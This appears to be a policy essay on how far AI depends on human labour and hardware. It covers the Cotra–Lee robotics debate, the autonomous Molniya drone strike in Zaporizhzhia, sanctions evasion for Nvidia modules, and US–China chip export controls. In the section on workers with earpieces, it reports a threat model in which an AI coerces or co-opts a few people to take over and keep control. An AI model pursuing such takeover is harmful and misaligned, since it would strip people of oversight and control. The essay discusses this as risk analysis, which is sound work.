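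Putting things together also seems harder than taking them apart. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that, by the company's figures, the previous model with five-fingered hands could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time. If the two steps are independent, it would replace a bulb about one time in three. DeepMind says the new model's success rates in the laboratory are 30 to 100% higher than its predecessor's. Even if the success rate for screwing in a bulb doubled to 72%, the robot would still fail more than a quarter of the time.

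None of these results comes from a repair job in a data centre or a military depot, and Google's HardwareDx only diagnoses faults. Replacing a server in a rack in a familiar building is a much narrower task than overhauling a ship's engine, so robots will probably be able to do it much sooner.

### A robot that breaks every week

Lee's second reason is that robots are expensive and less durable than people. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal minor injuries such as a cut finger on its own.

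If a robot works *W* hours between breakdowns and each repair takes *H* hours of robot labour, including making the spare parts, a fleet that repairs itself spends *H*/*W* of its working time on upkeep. For a robot that works 100 hours between breakdowns, a 20-hour repair uses a fifth of its labour. A 120-hour repair takes more labour than the robot supplies, so the fleet cannot keep itself going, however capable its software is.

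The robot tests of late 2026 do not measure *W*. Simulated humanoids do not wear out, and a success rate at Mercedes-Benz does not show how often someone had to replace a motor. Better software might reduce wear by making robots move more gently and fall less often, but it cannot make a bad elbow joint last ten years. The recent progress therefore supports Cotra on skill but leaves Lee's argument about durability mostly unaffected.

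On numbers, Cotra pointed to growth. She believed that manufacturers were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and asked whether one should extrapolate if production doubled every year. If production starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually, the total passes 10 million in the tenth year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, so the two forecasts are quite close once the doubling starts. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start.

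The result also depends on how long the robots last. If each lasts five years, about 9.9 million of the 10.2 million built in ten years would still be working. If each breaks for good after a week, only about 100,000 would be working at any time in the tenth year.

Brooks agrees with Lee, writing that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He has been especially scornful of humanoid robots. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, reports that Brooks called Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Lee's own example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch on a university campus. He visited the company and wrote that the robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but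 the robots were still not everywhere, even though they had needed no major breakthrough.

### What the people in the chip plant know

Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings a particular machine needs. People learn this tacit knowledge by doing the job and rarely write it down.

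Cotra answered that AI companies would want to train their systems on this knowledge because it is valuable. She added that an AI that learned quickly enough could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She expects both to be much further along in ten years.

If a data centre loses only 3.5% of its chips a year, an AI has a long time to learn how to make new ones, as long as it can keep the power and cooling running. It wouldn't have to match TSMC's best chips. Older, simpler ones would do if it had enough of them, although they would need more electricity. But learning by trial and error uses up materials and machines, and a mistake that damaged the only working lithography machine could halt production.

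Collier thought TSMC would have a strong incentive to automate all this work, and Cotra pointed out that AI companies were already straining TSMC's capacity. Lee agreed that more chip plants would be profitable, but doubted that replacing the workers would make the plants run much faster. He expects companies to build specialised robots that do 95 to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest. At many factories, having someone carry a box of parts to a robot is cheaper than building a robot that can walk.

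If Lee is right, the commercial incentive to replace workers weakens just before machines become independent, because the last few workers cost very little compared with what they make possible. Armed forces have other reasons to replace people, such as the risk that a depot near the front will come under fire. DARPA was willing to pay for a ship without a crew, and an army might well buy an expensive repair robot that no car manufacturer would want. But a self-sufficient force would also need automated copper mines, and an army has much less reason to automate a mine on another continent.

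### People with cameras and earpieces

Cotra thinks weaker milestones will matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency, and the most important of them still includes people. In her example, an AI population depends on a thousand humans who do unskilled physical work. They wear cameras on their heads and get instructions from the AI through earpieces. Millions of robots do most of the other physical work.

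Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, but he hoped the people would refuse to put up with it. He also thought a thousand was far too low and at one point suggested tens of millions. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to map the whole chain and track how the number changes.

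The machines would still depend on human labour in such a world, so the first two steps of the argument from dependence would hold, but the third would be doubtful. A technician who alone knows how to fix a cooling system can demand a great deal before returning to work. If an AI can guide an untrained person through the same repair, the employer can replace that technician by the next morning. Workers would therefore have less bargaining power, whether or not they would try to use it.

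The number of people is by itself a poor measure of their bargaining power. A thousand specialists whose skills take ten years to learn could halt the system, while a million labourers might struggle to do so if ten million others were willing to replace them. Labourers at a remote mine regain some bargaining power because the mine cannot easily find new workers overnight. A small workforce is also easier to pay off or threaten. Cotra warns that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few whom it coerces or who willingly change sides could be enough for a takeover.

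Workers who rely on an AI's instructions through an earpiece can't repair the data centre that runs the AI after a complete failure, because the instructions stop too. A careful owner would keep some skilled staff for such failures, and those people would have real bargaining power.

Cotra herself says that AI systems might take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. In a later post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposes a scale for how far machines have replaced people in an industry. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep production going without people. At "parity", removing the machines would slow the work more than removing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. She expects that by the time machines reach supremacy in producing AI, every country will rely entirely on an automated military. Armies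 could plausibly be fully automated much earlier, since a government can automate the fighting while people still mine the metal and run the power stations.

Lee has argued against letting AI control weapons and other key infrastructure. He doubts that a rogue AI could build an army in secret, because a large factory needs a permit and its workers would soon realise what they were making. A government that wanted an automated army would have neither problem. One of his readers went further and suggested banning robots dexterous enough to maintain themselves, so that computers would still need people. The reader thought such a ban would be easier to police than a rule about who may control a robot, since dexterity is easier to detect than an internet connection, but admitted that the economic cost would be huge. The ban would also require each army to give up robot mechanics while it suspected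 its rivals of building them.

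## A cheap computer in an expendable drone: Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

An expendable drone flies once and explodes, so it never needs a mechanic, human or robotic. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone of this kind, a Molniya, killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators say it had no radio link to an operator and carried a small Nvidia computer that was meant to pick the exact spot to hit. If they are right, any power that suppliers had to stop the drone by withholding parts or services ended once it was launched.

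The regional governor said Russian drones had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning, IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* reported. That evening, RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reported that the strike, on the grounds of a station, had killed two people and wounded nine. The death toll later rose to three: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

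Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a fuller reconstruction that The New York Times published in August. Operators launched the drone towards the station and let its software set the final aim point. But the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three. So the software did not target them, and a human pilot watching the video might have avoided the building.

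### What the investigators found

The reconstruction relies on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of this Molniya and of others that hit the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none sent out radio signals. The wreckage contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers that Nvidia sells for robots and cameras. Their data were not encrypted, so the experts could open the stored images of terrain and read code that showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

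The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drone, but it could have flown to stored coordinates and dived without choosing a target. The claim about target selection depends mainly on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described.

Outsiders have confirmed part of the account. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were Jetson Orins, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, and Gizmodo reports that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. The drone exploded before it reached the propane tanks, so the claim that it was aiming at them is an inference from the objects in its code and the direction it was heading.

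Ukrainians had found this kind of drone before the attack. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported a Molniya carrying only a camera and a computer. He later wrote that Russia was using them on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. But he also said that both sides were in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Both statements can be true if the tests are large, and Russia has plenty of Molniyas to test with.

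Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her claim covers only Russian drones and civilian deaths, and a broader one might be wrong. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met and killed two Russian soldiers. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which uses data up to January 2026, also mentions civilian casualties from another Russian drone that was probably fully autonomous, so even Bondar's claim may depend on how much documentation is required.

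### From launch to impact

A drone like this does its work in four steps:

1. Before launch, people load a course, images of the terrain along it, and a recogniser, which is a neural network that they have trained on pictures of the things it should attack.
2. In flight, the computer compares what the camera sees with the stored images and corrects the course. It needs no satellite signal, so jamming GPS has no effect.
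3. Near the target area, the recogniser searches each camera image for objects that it knows, and the software picks one.
4. The computer steers so that the chosen object stays in the middle of the picture until the drone hits it.

The stored images and the list of objects come from the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. Other details come from the V2U, a more elaborate Russian drone. It recognises objects with YOLOv5, a freely available program that draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label and a confidence score. The V2U also has a laser altimeter, which helps it fly low.

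Earlier Molniyas could already fly the final approach on their own. An operator picked a target on the screen, and the drone followed that patch of contrast in the image, even if jamming cut the signal. It could not distinguish a tank from a tractor. In the newer version, the recogniser picks the target instead of the operator.

When a drone flies without a radio link, defenders have no signal to jam, and Beskrestnov warned that the radio detectors people use to notice approaching drones would no longer save them. The attackers also cannot call the drone back. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a 40 km flight takes 24 minutes. If a school bus stops at the petrol station during that time, nobody who sees the bus can call off the strike.

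How well such recognisers work is uncertain. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither side was using drones with AI at scale. It described footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet, a more expensive Russian attack drone, locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said small quadcopters had trouble following moving targets and their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. At 100 km/h, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

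Part of that assessment is now out of date, but the petrol station attacked on 6 July was an easy target. It was large and appeared on maps, and its propane tanks were stationary and in plain view. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how such a drone would perform against a camouflaged gun. Even against this target, one drone flew into a building and some of the others failed to explode.

### Why a small computer is enough

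A module that a Ukrainian general reported in another Russian drone can perform 67 trillion operations a second, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. That matches the speed of the cheapest Jetson Orin, which has eight gigabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware gives its starting price as $249. Nobody has published which version the Zaporizhzhia drones carried.

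Nvidia rates its H100 data-centre accelerator at just under 4,000 trillion operations a second for the same kind of calculation. The H100 is about 60 times as fast as the module, has ten times the memory and costs roughly a hundred times as much. It can also draw 700 watts, far too much for a small drone, while the module draws 25 or less.

The module could not hold the best openly available language models, which take up about a terabyte. But a recogniser is tiny by comparison. The small version of YOLOv5 needs about 16.5 billion operations for each image, by its developer's figures. At 30 images a second, that makes

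16.5 billion × 30 ≈ 0.5 trillion operations a second,

or less than 1% of the module's rated speed. Real programs never reach the rated speed, and the module has to match terrain as well. Even at a tenth of its rating, though, it would have more than ten times the speed that the recogniser needs.

Price matters as much as speed. According to CSIS, a Molniya originally cost around $300, compared with an estimated $50,000 for a Lancet. Adding the cheapest module nearly doubles the price of the basic Molniya, but about 90 Molniyas with the module would still cost only as much as one Lancet. CSIS also notes that jamming makes it impractical to run the AI on a distant server, so armies have a strong reason to put the computer in the drone even when they own a data centre.

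### The same module in other weapons

Jetson Orins have turned up in several Russian weapons, and what they do there is better established for some than for others.

The clearest case is the V2U. The Institute for the Study of War reported that in May 2025 Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day of a type that matches the V2U, in tests with groups of two to six. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted that June and July had modems for mobile phone networks. By October and November the modems were gone, so an operator could no longer have instructed the drone in flight. CSIS reports that the drones may recognise one another by markings on their wings, which would let a group fly together without radio, but says it inferred this from images.

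The MS001 is a version of the Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Iran first supplied to Russia. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that, according to the Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov, the MS001 carries a Jetson Orin and a thermal camera and identifies targets without coordinates. Ukraine's database of recovered parts lists a Jetson Orin kit from a Shahed-136, which makes his claim about the hardware more credible than his claim about what it does. Claims about autonomy are often exaggerated. For example, Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of Lancets attacking sea drones thought that a person had steered the Lancets to the end.

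In August Ukraine's military intelligence service announced that it had found the module in a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile* reports that the service said only that the module may indicate the use of AI. The Insider gives the module's date of manufacture as March 2025, so Russia cannot have stockpiled it before the war. New chips were still reaching Russian weapons makers three years after the invasion, despite the sanctions.

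### How the modules reach Russia

American rules on AI chips mostly concern large accelerators for data centres, and Tom's Hardware notes that small modules fall outside them. Under the 2023 US rule, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the main threshold is 4,800. The cheapest Jetson Orin scores roughly 67 × 8 = 536 at most, and a hobbyist in most countries can buy one without a licence.

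The module's low power makes it easy to sell almost everywhere, but does not make it legal to send to Russia. In 2020 the United States banned unlicensed exports of certain programmable chips to Russia for military purposes. In 2022 it imposed a broader embargo on chips, whoever the buyer was, according to The Insider's *Poor man's lend-lease*. But a company in a third country can buy a few hundred modules legally and then pass them on to Russia.

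The Finnish broadcaster Yle used customs data to measure this trade and found that at least $108 million worth of Nvidia parts had reached Russia since February 2022 through at least 300 companies, as Tom's Hardware's *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* reports. Most of the companies made only one shipment, so sanctioning them afterwards would be too late to stop any shipments. Most of the goods were already under EU or US sanctions when they left, and nearly 80 of the sellers later came under sanctions themselves, according to UNN's *Russian companies purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia components*.

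China had more suppliers than any other country, but some shipments came from the EU. Minfin's *Чипы Nvidia оказались в российских ракетах и дронах* (2026) describes a Finnish company that sent Nvidia chips at least once to a St Petersburg firm under EU sanctions. The authorities suspect the Finnish company's head of breaking the law, which he denies.

Yle's total is a minimum, and the true figure is probably much higher. CSIS cites reports from 2024 that servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other advanced components went from India to Russia. It is also unclear how much of the $108 million was spent on Jetson modules rather than larger chips or ordinary graphics cards.

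Still, Yle's total of more than $20 million a year is about three times what it would cost to put the cheapest module in every Molniya-2. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of these drones in September 2025. Equipping them all at the module's list price would have cost about $550,000 for the month, or $6.6 million a year at that rate. Customs officers could therefore stop two thirds of the trade and the rest would still be enough for every Molniya-2, if the buyers spent all of it on modules. The real margin is smaller, because smugglers charge more than the list price and other weapons need chips too.

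Nvidia says that it does not sell the modules in Russia, that resellers offer them widely and that it cannot track where each one goes. In an interview quoted by *Yle*, the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, argued that a company that can control its supply channels is responsible for them. Nvidia could hardly follow every $249 board through several owners, but it could ask more of its distributors, and it did not answer Yle's questions about how it checks its customers. Proposals to build location checks into chips would not help much once a drone is flying, because a module with no antenna cannot report its location.

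### What people still supply before launch

The Molniya needed no repair, data centre or supplier after launch, but it had relied on people for a good deal before then. Not all of those people could have made a difference by refusing to help.

Volunteers designed the first Molniyas in garage workshops, using foam, plywood and other simple materials, and the government later paid for mass production. Many small workshops could presumably make such an airframe, so a workers' strike or the bombing of one factory would not delay production for long.

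The electronics are harder to replace. After taking Russian weapons apart for two years, Ukraine's military intelligence service concluded that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own. The service had a reason to stress this, since it published the finding with a call for tougher sanctions, but a count by CSIS supports it. CSIS identified 705 parts relevant to AI in drones that Ukraine had recovered. American companies made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while Chinese companies made less than 9% of all the parts.

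China matters much more as a route. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through it. The companies that make the parts are mostly American and at least nominally willing to refuse Russia, but many of the traders who deliver them are beyond the reach of American law until the US government identifies them.

The recovered parts also show what Russia finds convenient to buy, which may differ from what it cannot do without. The recogniser needs about half a trillion operations a second, and cheap Chinese hobby boards offer several trillion. If Russia could no longer get Jetsons, its engineers would have to rewrite software for a different chip and might have to accept a slower or less accurate recogniser. That would be a nuisance and might delay them by some months. Russia could also go back to Molniyas that need an operator to pick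 the target, which would restore some human control without ending the attacks.

Stockpiling would further reduce the effect of an embargo. At list price, a year's supply of modules for the Molniya-2 costs about as much as 130 Lancets. A government that expected an embargo could easily buy that many modules in advance, so a cut in supplies would not affect its drones until the second year of a war. Restricting small modules is therefore a poor way to discourage a short war, though it might affect a long one.

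Training the recogniser takes relatively little computing power. By the developer's figures, the small version of YOLOv5 trains in about two days on a single older data-centre chip. Good pictures are probably scarcer, since people have to collect and label thousands of them, and do it again when the enemy changes its camouflage. Beskrestnov believes that Russia uses the V2U to train its network. One version of that drone carries no warhead and lands by parachute, so it could bring pictures back.

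A drone that looks for propane tanks does not need chips like Nvidia's H100 and H200, but larger models do, and a supplier's refusal to sell them can still cause problems. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія в обхід санкцій закупила чипів Nvidia на понад 100 млн євро* describes middlemen in China who had been sending these chips to Russia. When they ran short, they tried to place an urgent order with an American company, which turned them down for fear of prosecution.

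Finally, people chose where to send the drone. Russian forces attacked petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia all through 6 July because commanders decided to, and those commanders could have called off each attack at any time before launch. A commander who sends a drone to a petrol station full of motorists is mainly responsible for the choice of target, whatever the software does in the last few hundred metres.

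How much the commander decides depends on the drone. CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If that account is accurate, the commanders' choice of area did not even determine where the drones attacked.

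## Chip and component export controls between the United States and China

American AI chip rules mainly target China and don't cover the small computers in Russia's drones. Since 2022 the US government has tried to hold back China's military AI by withholding the hardware it runs on, the largest attempt so far to put the argument from dependence into practice.

### How the rules changed

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would normally reject applications. The rule covered chips that could both compute and exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections than the restricted A100 and H100. A year later the department dropped the connection-speed criterion, so the new chips needed licences too. Since then the main criterion has been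 a chip's score for computing performance. The threshold is 4,800, and the cheap Jetson module scores far below it.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores about half the threshold but has faster memory than the H100. Fast memory matters for running a trained model because the chip must reread the model's parameters for each piece of text it produces. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. In August it announced that Nvidia could sell in China if it gave the U.S. government 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

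In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing speed. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the details in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, would judge applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, and sales to military buyers remained banned. An independent American laboratory also had to test samples, which could confirm the chips' capabilities but not who would use them later.

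| Chip | Score | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Rule for China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest Jetson Orin | about 540 | about 100 | below the main threshold |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | licence needed because of its memory |
| A100 | about 5,000 | about 2,000 | licence needed |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | licence needed, case by case |
| B200 (a newer Nvidia chip) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | licence normally refused |

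Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. The 2023 rule barred exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly cover computing power that a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore sold to Chinese customers by the hour, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Imports of AI chips into those countries rose sharply. A new rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that gives companies from China and 21 other countries access to chips with a combined performance score of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

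The day after the bureau released the rule, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why. Around 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). Both governments were therefore restricting the trade by the end of 2026.

### Chips for China's armed forces

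Purchasing notices from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) suggest that it is willing to rely on American chips, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that it would not because it could not trust them. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to help model how objects appear to radar-like and infrared sensors, using two Chinese language models. Another unit wanted time on a supercomputer and required a supplier that could offer Nvidia V100s or A100s.

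WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, found in more than 3,800 records that PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and that nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) traces 374 companies involved in this market, some of them shell firms. Sellers often hid American accelerators inside servers they presented as Chinese. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not end the PLA's access to the chips.

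A request for American chips does not show that they were delivered, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate how many the PLA uses. Many of the notices they read require Chinese technology. American officials are less cautious. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, reports that the nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking US chips.

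Nvidia responds that the quantities are tiny. Its spokesman John Rizzo said advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. That is a fair point about leading language models, but many military tasks need far fewer chips.

The satellite company Chang Guang provides an example. It trained a family of models to find and classify objects in satellite images, using more than 15 million pictures, as *CGEarthEye* (2025) describes. The training took 150 days on sixteen A800s, according to Loupia (2026), in *Seize puces NVIDIA ont entraîné l'IA d'un satellite acheté par l'Iran*. That comes to

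16 × 150 × 24 = 57,600 chip-hours,

which a hundred thousand such chips could supply in 35 minutes if the work divided perfectly. Chang Guang has said in a regulatory filing that its technology helps build a worldwide database of military assets. Iran's Revolutionary Guard bought one of its satellites and reportedly used it in connection with strikes on American bases in March 2026, but as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (2026) points out, nobody has shown that the AI model played any part.

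The PLA can also benefit from chips it does not own. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its language models on Nvidia hardware, and PLA units have asked for systems that use these models to direct groups of uncrewed vehicles and to practise cyberattacks. An export licence for a civilian company may therefore help the military. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the US government had approved 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD by May 2026. Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military, and the Pentagon added the other three in June.

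EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that approvals for all Chinese customers covered about 880,000 chips, which the records list as "Approved, not shipped". Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. If she meant these licences, her figure overstates what arrived.

### Smuggling and the hearing of 3 December 2026

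Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the problem was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). A year earlier he had said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

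In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That could be true even if thousands of chips were diverted.

Most of the senators' questions about smuggling concerned Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025 after inspections of some shipments were blocked. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. He also denied giving confidential information to a former Megaspeed executive with whom he had a relationship. Members of two House committees said Teter had contradicted Huang in separate testimony, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*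 (2026).

In another case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export Nvidia H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. Warehouse workers had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the total is about 5,300 chips. That would be a small addition to China's commercial data centres, but it is more than 300 times the number the PLA laboratory asked for.

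Huang now says no company can stop smuggling alone. The trade in Jetson modules supports this claim, though it also suits Nvidia by spreading the blame. Nvidia has developed software to help detect diverted chips, and members of both parties in Congress support two bills that would tighten the controls. Another idea is to have chips check their own location, but this raises technical problems.

### What China can make

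Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will reportedly produce 750,000 of its newest model in 2026. Bresnick writes that this amounts to less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If each Huawei chip does half the work of an H100, the year's output equals 375,000 H100s. If the world's stock triples again in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will grow from the equivalent of 20 million H100s to 60 million, and Huawei will account for about 0.9% of the increase.

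Chinese manufacturers cannot buy the best lithography machines, so they use older tools, which makes production inefficient. They have done better with the fast memory that AI chips need. The company Zhipu has trained a model entirely on Chinese chips.

Huawei's output is small compared with America's but large compared with many military needs. The sixteen A800s in Chang Guang's project have about the computing speed of five H100s, so one year of Huawei's production could equip more than 70,000 such projects. The PLA would have to compete with Chinese companies for those chips, but the government could presumably give priority to projects it considered vital. Export controls are therefore much better at keeping China behind in total computing power than at preventing its armed forces from obtaining a particular AI model.

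### After the supply stops

After a country loses its foreign chip supplies, the gap between having enough chips and having as many as a rival grows. Suppose two countries each own computing power equal to one million H100s. Country A loses all foreign supplies, and 9% of its chips fail each year (Bader's rate). Country B's stock doubles every year, which is slower than the world's stock grew in 2025. If A has no chip plants, it has the equivalent of 0.91^*t* million H100s left after *t* years. If it can make as much as Huawei does now, it still loses 9% of its stock each year but adds the equivalent of 0.375 million H100s.

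| Years after the cut-off | A without chip plants (millions) | A with chip plants (millions) | B (millions) | A's stock as a share of B's, without and with plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 100% and 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 2 | 46% and 64% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 4 | 21% and 39% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 8 | 9% and 22% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 2.19 | 32 | 2% and 7% |

After five years, A without plants still has 62% of its original computing power, but only 2% of B's. Nearly all of this gap comes from B's growth, so the failure rate hardly affects it. At a failure rate of 3.5% a year, as on the supercomputer Titan, A would have 2.6% of B's computing power.

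The gap would matter a great deal for the largest models. Suppose B uses a tenth of its chips for three months to train its best model. To do the same in the fifth year, A would need all of its chips for more than 15 months without plants, or more than four months with them. The gap would matter little if A's army only wanted to update a model for satellite images.

The example assumes that B can keep doubling its stock. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, production of AI computing power has been more than tripling each year but is running into the limits of existing factories. The shortage also makes old chips more valuable. Renting an H100 costs more now than it did several years ago, and Meta plans to keep some older data centres running for longer.

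Companies that rent chips have no stock of their own. ByteDance and Alibaba train models in data centres outside China, and if an operator ends the contract, the customer loses that computing power the same day. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule can also apply to chips already in place if a foreign data centre starts using them for customers from the listed countries. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face possible restrictions on future supplies. Restricting rentals lets the United States reduce China's computing power faster than stopping exports would, but only the part that Chinese companies rent abroad.

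### What an army needs large chips for

Armed forces can use data-centre chips to train models, search intelligence for patterns, simulate weapons and run the language models that help staff officers plan. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 covering this kind of work, from command and intelligence to targeting. Bresnick thinks the PLA may be especially keen on software that supports decisions, because Chinese strategists worry about inexperienced officers.

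The sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory requested would be more than enough to run a trained language model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so sixteen could hold eight copies.

A weapon in the field usually needs much less computing power, as the Molniya drone shows. Bresnick, who favours strict controls, accepts that several military uses of AI, particularly in computer vision, do not necessarily require advanced chips. Controls on large accelerators therefore cannot stop an army from using drones it already has, but they may slow the development of a successor that depends on a much larger model.

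War could suddenly increase demand for large chips, because armies will have to retrain their models as the enemy changes its camouflage, jamming and tactics. Katherine Carroll, a major in the US Space Force, warns in QOSHE's *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026) that the United States itself may run short. Its classified models have to run in government data centres that are physically separate from commercial networks. In a crisis, she writes, faster access to commercial chips could let the military retrain an important model in days instead of weeks.

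In a hypothetical case where retraining takes a million chip-hours, a classified centre with 1,000 free chips would need about six weeks, while 10,000 chips would do it in about four days. The government could not simply order the other 9,000 when war broke out, because TSMC's most advanced production line is fully booked through 2028.

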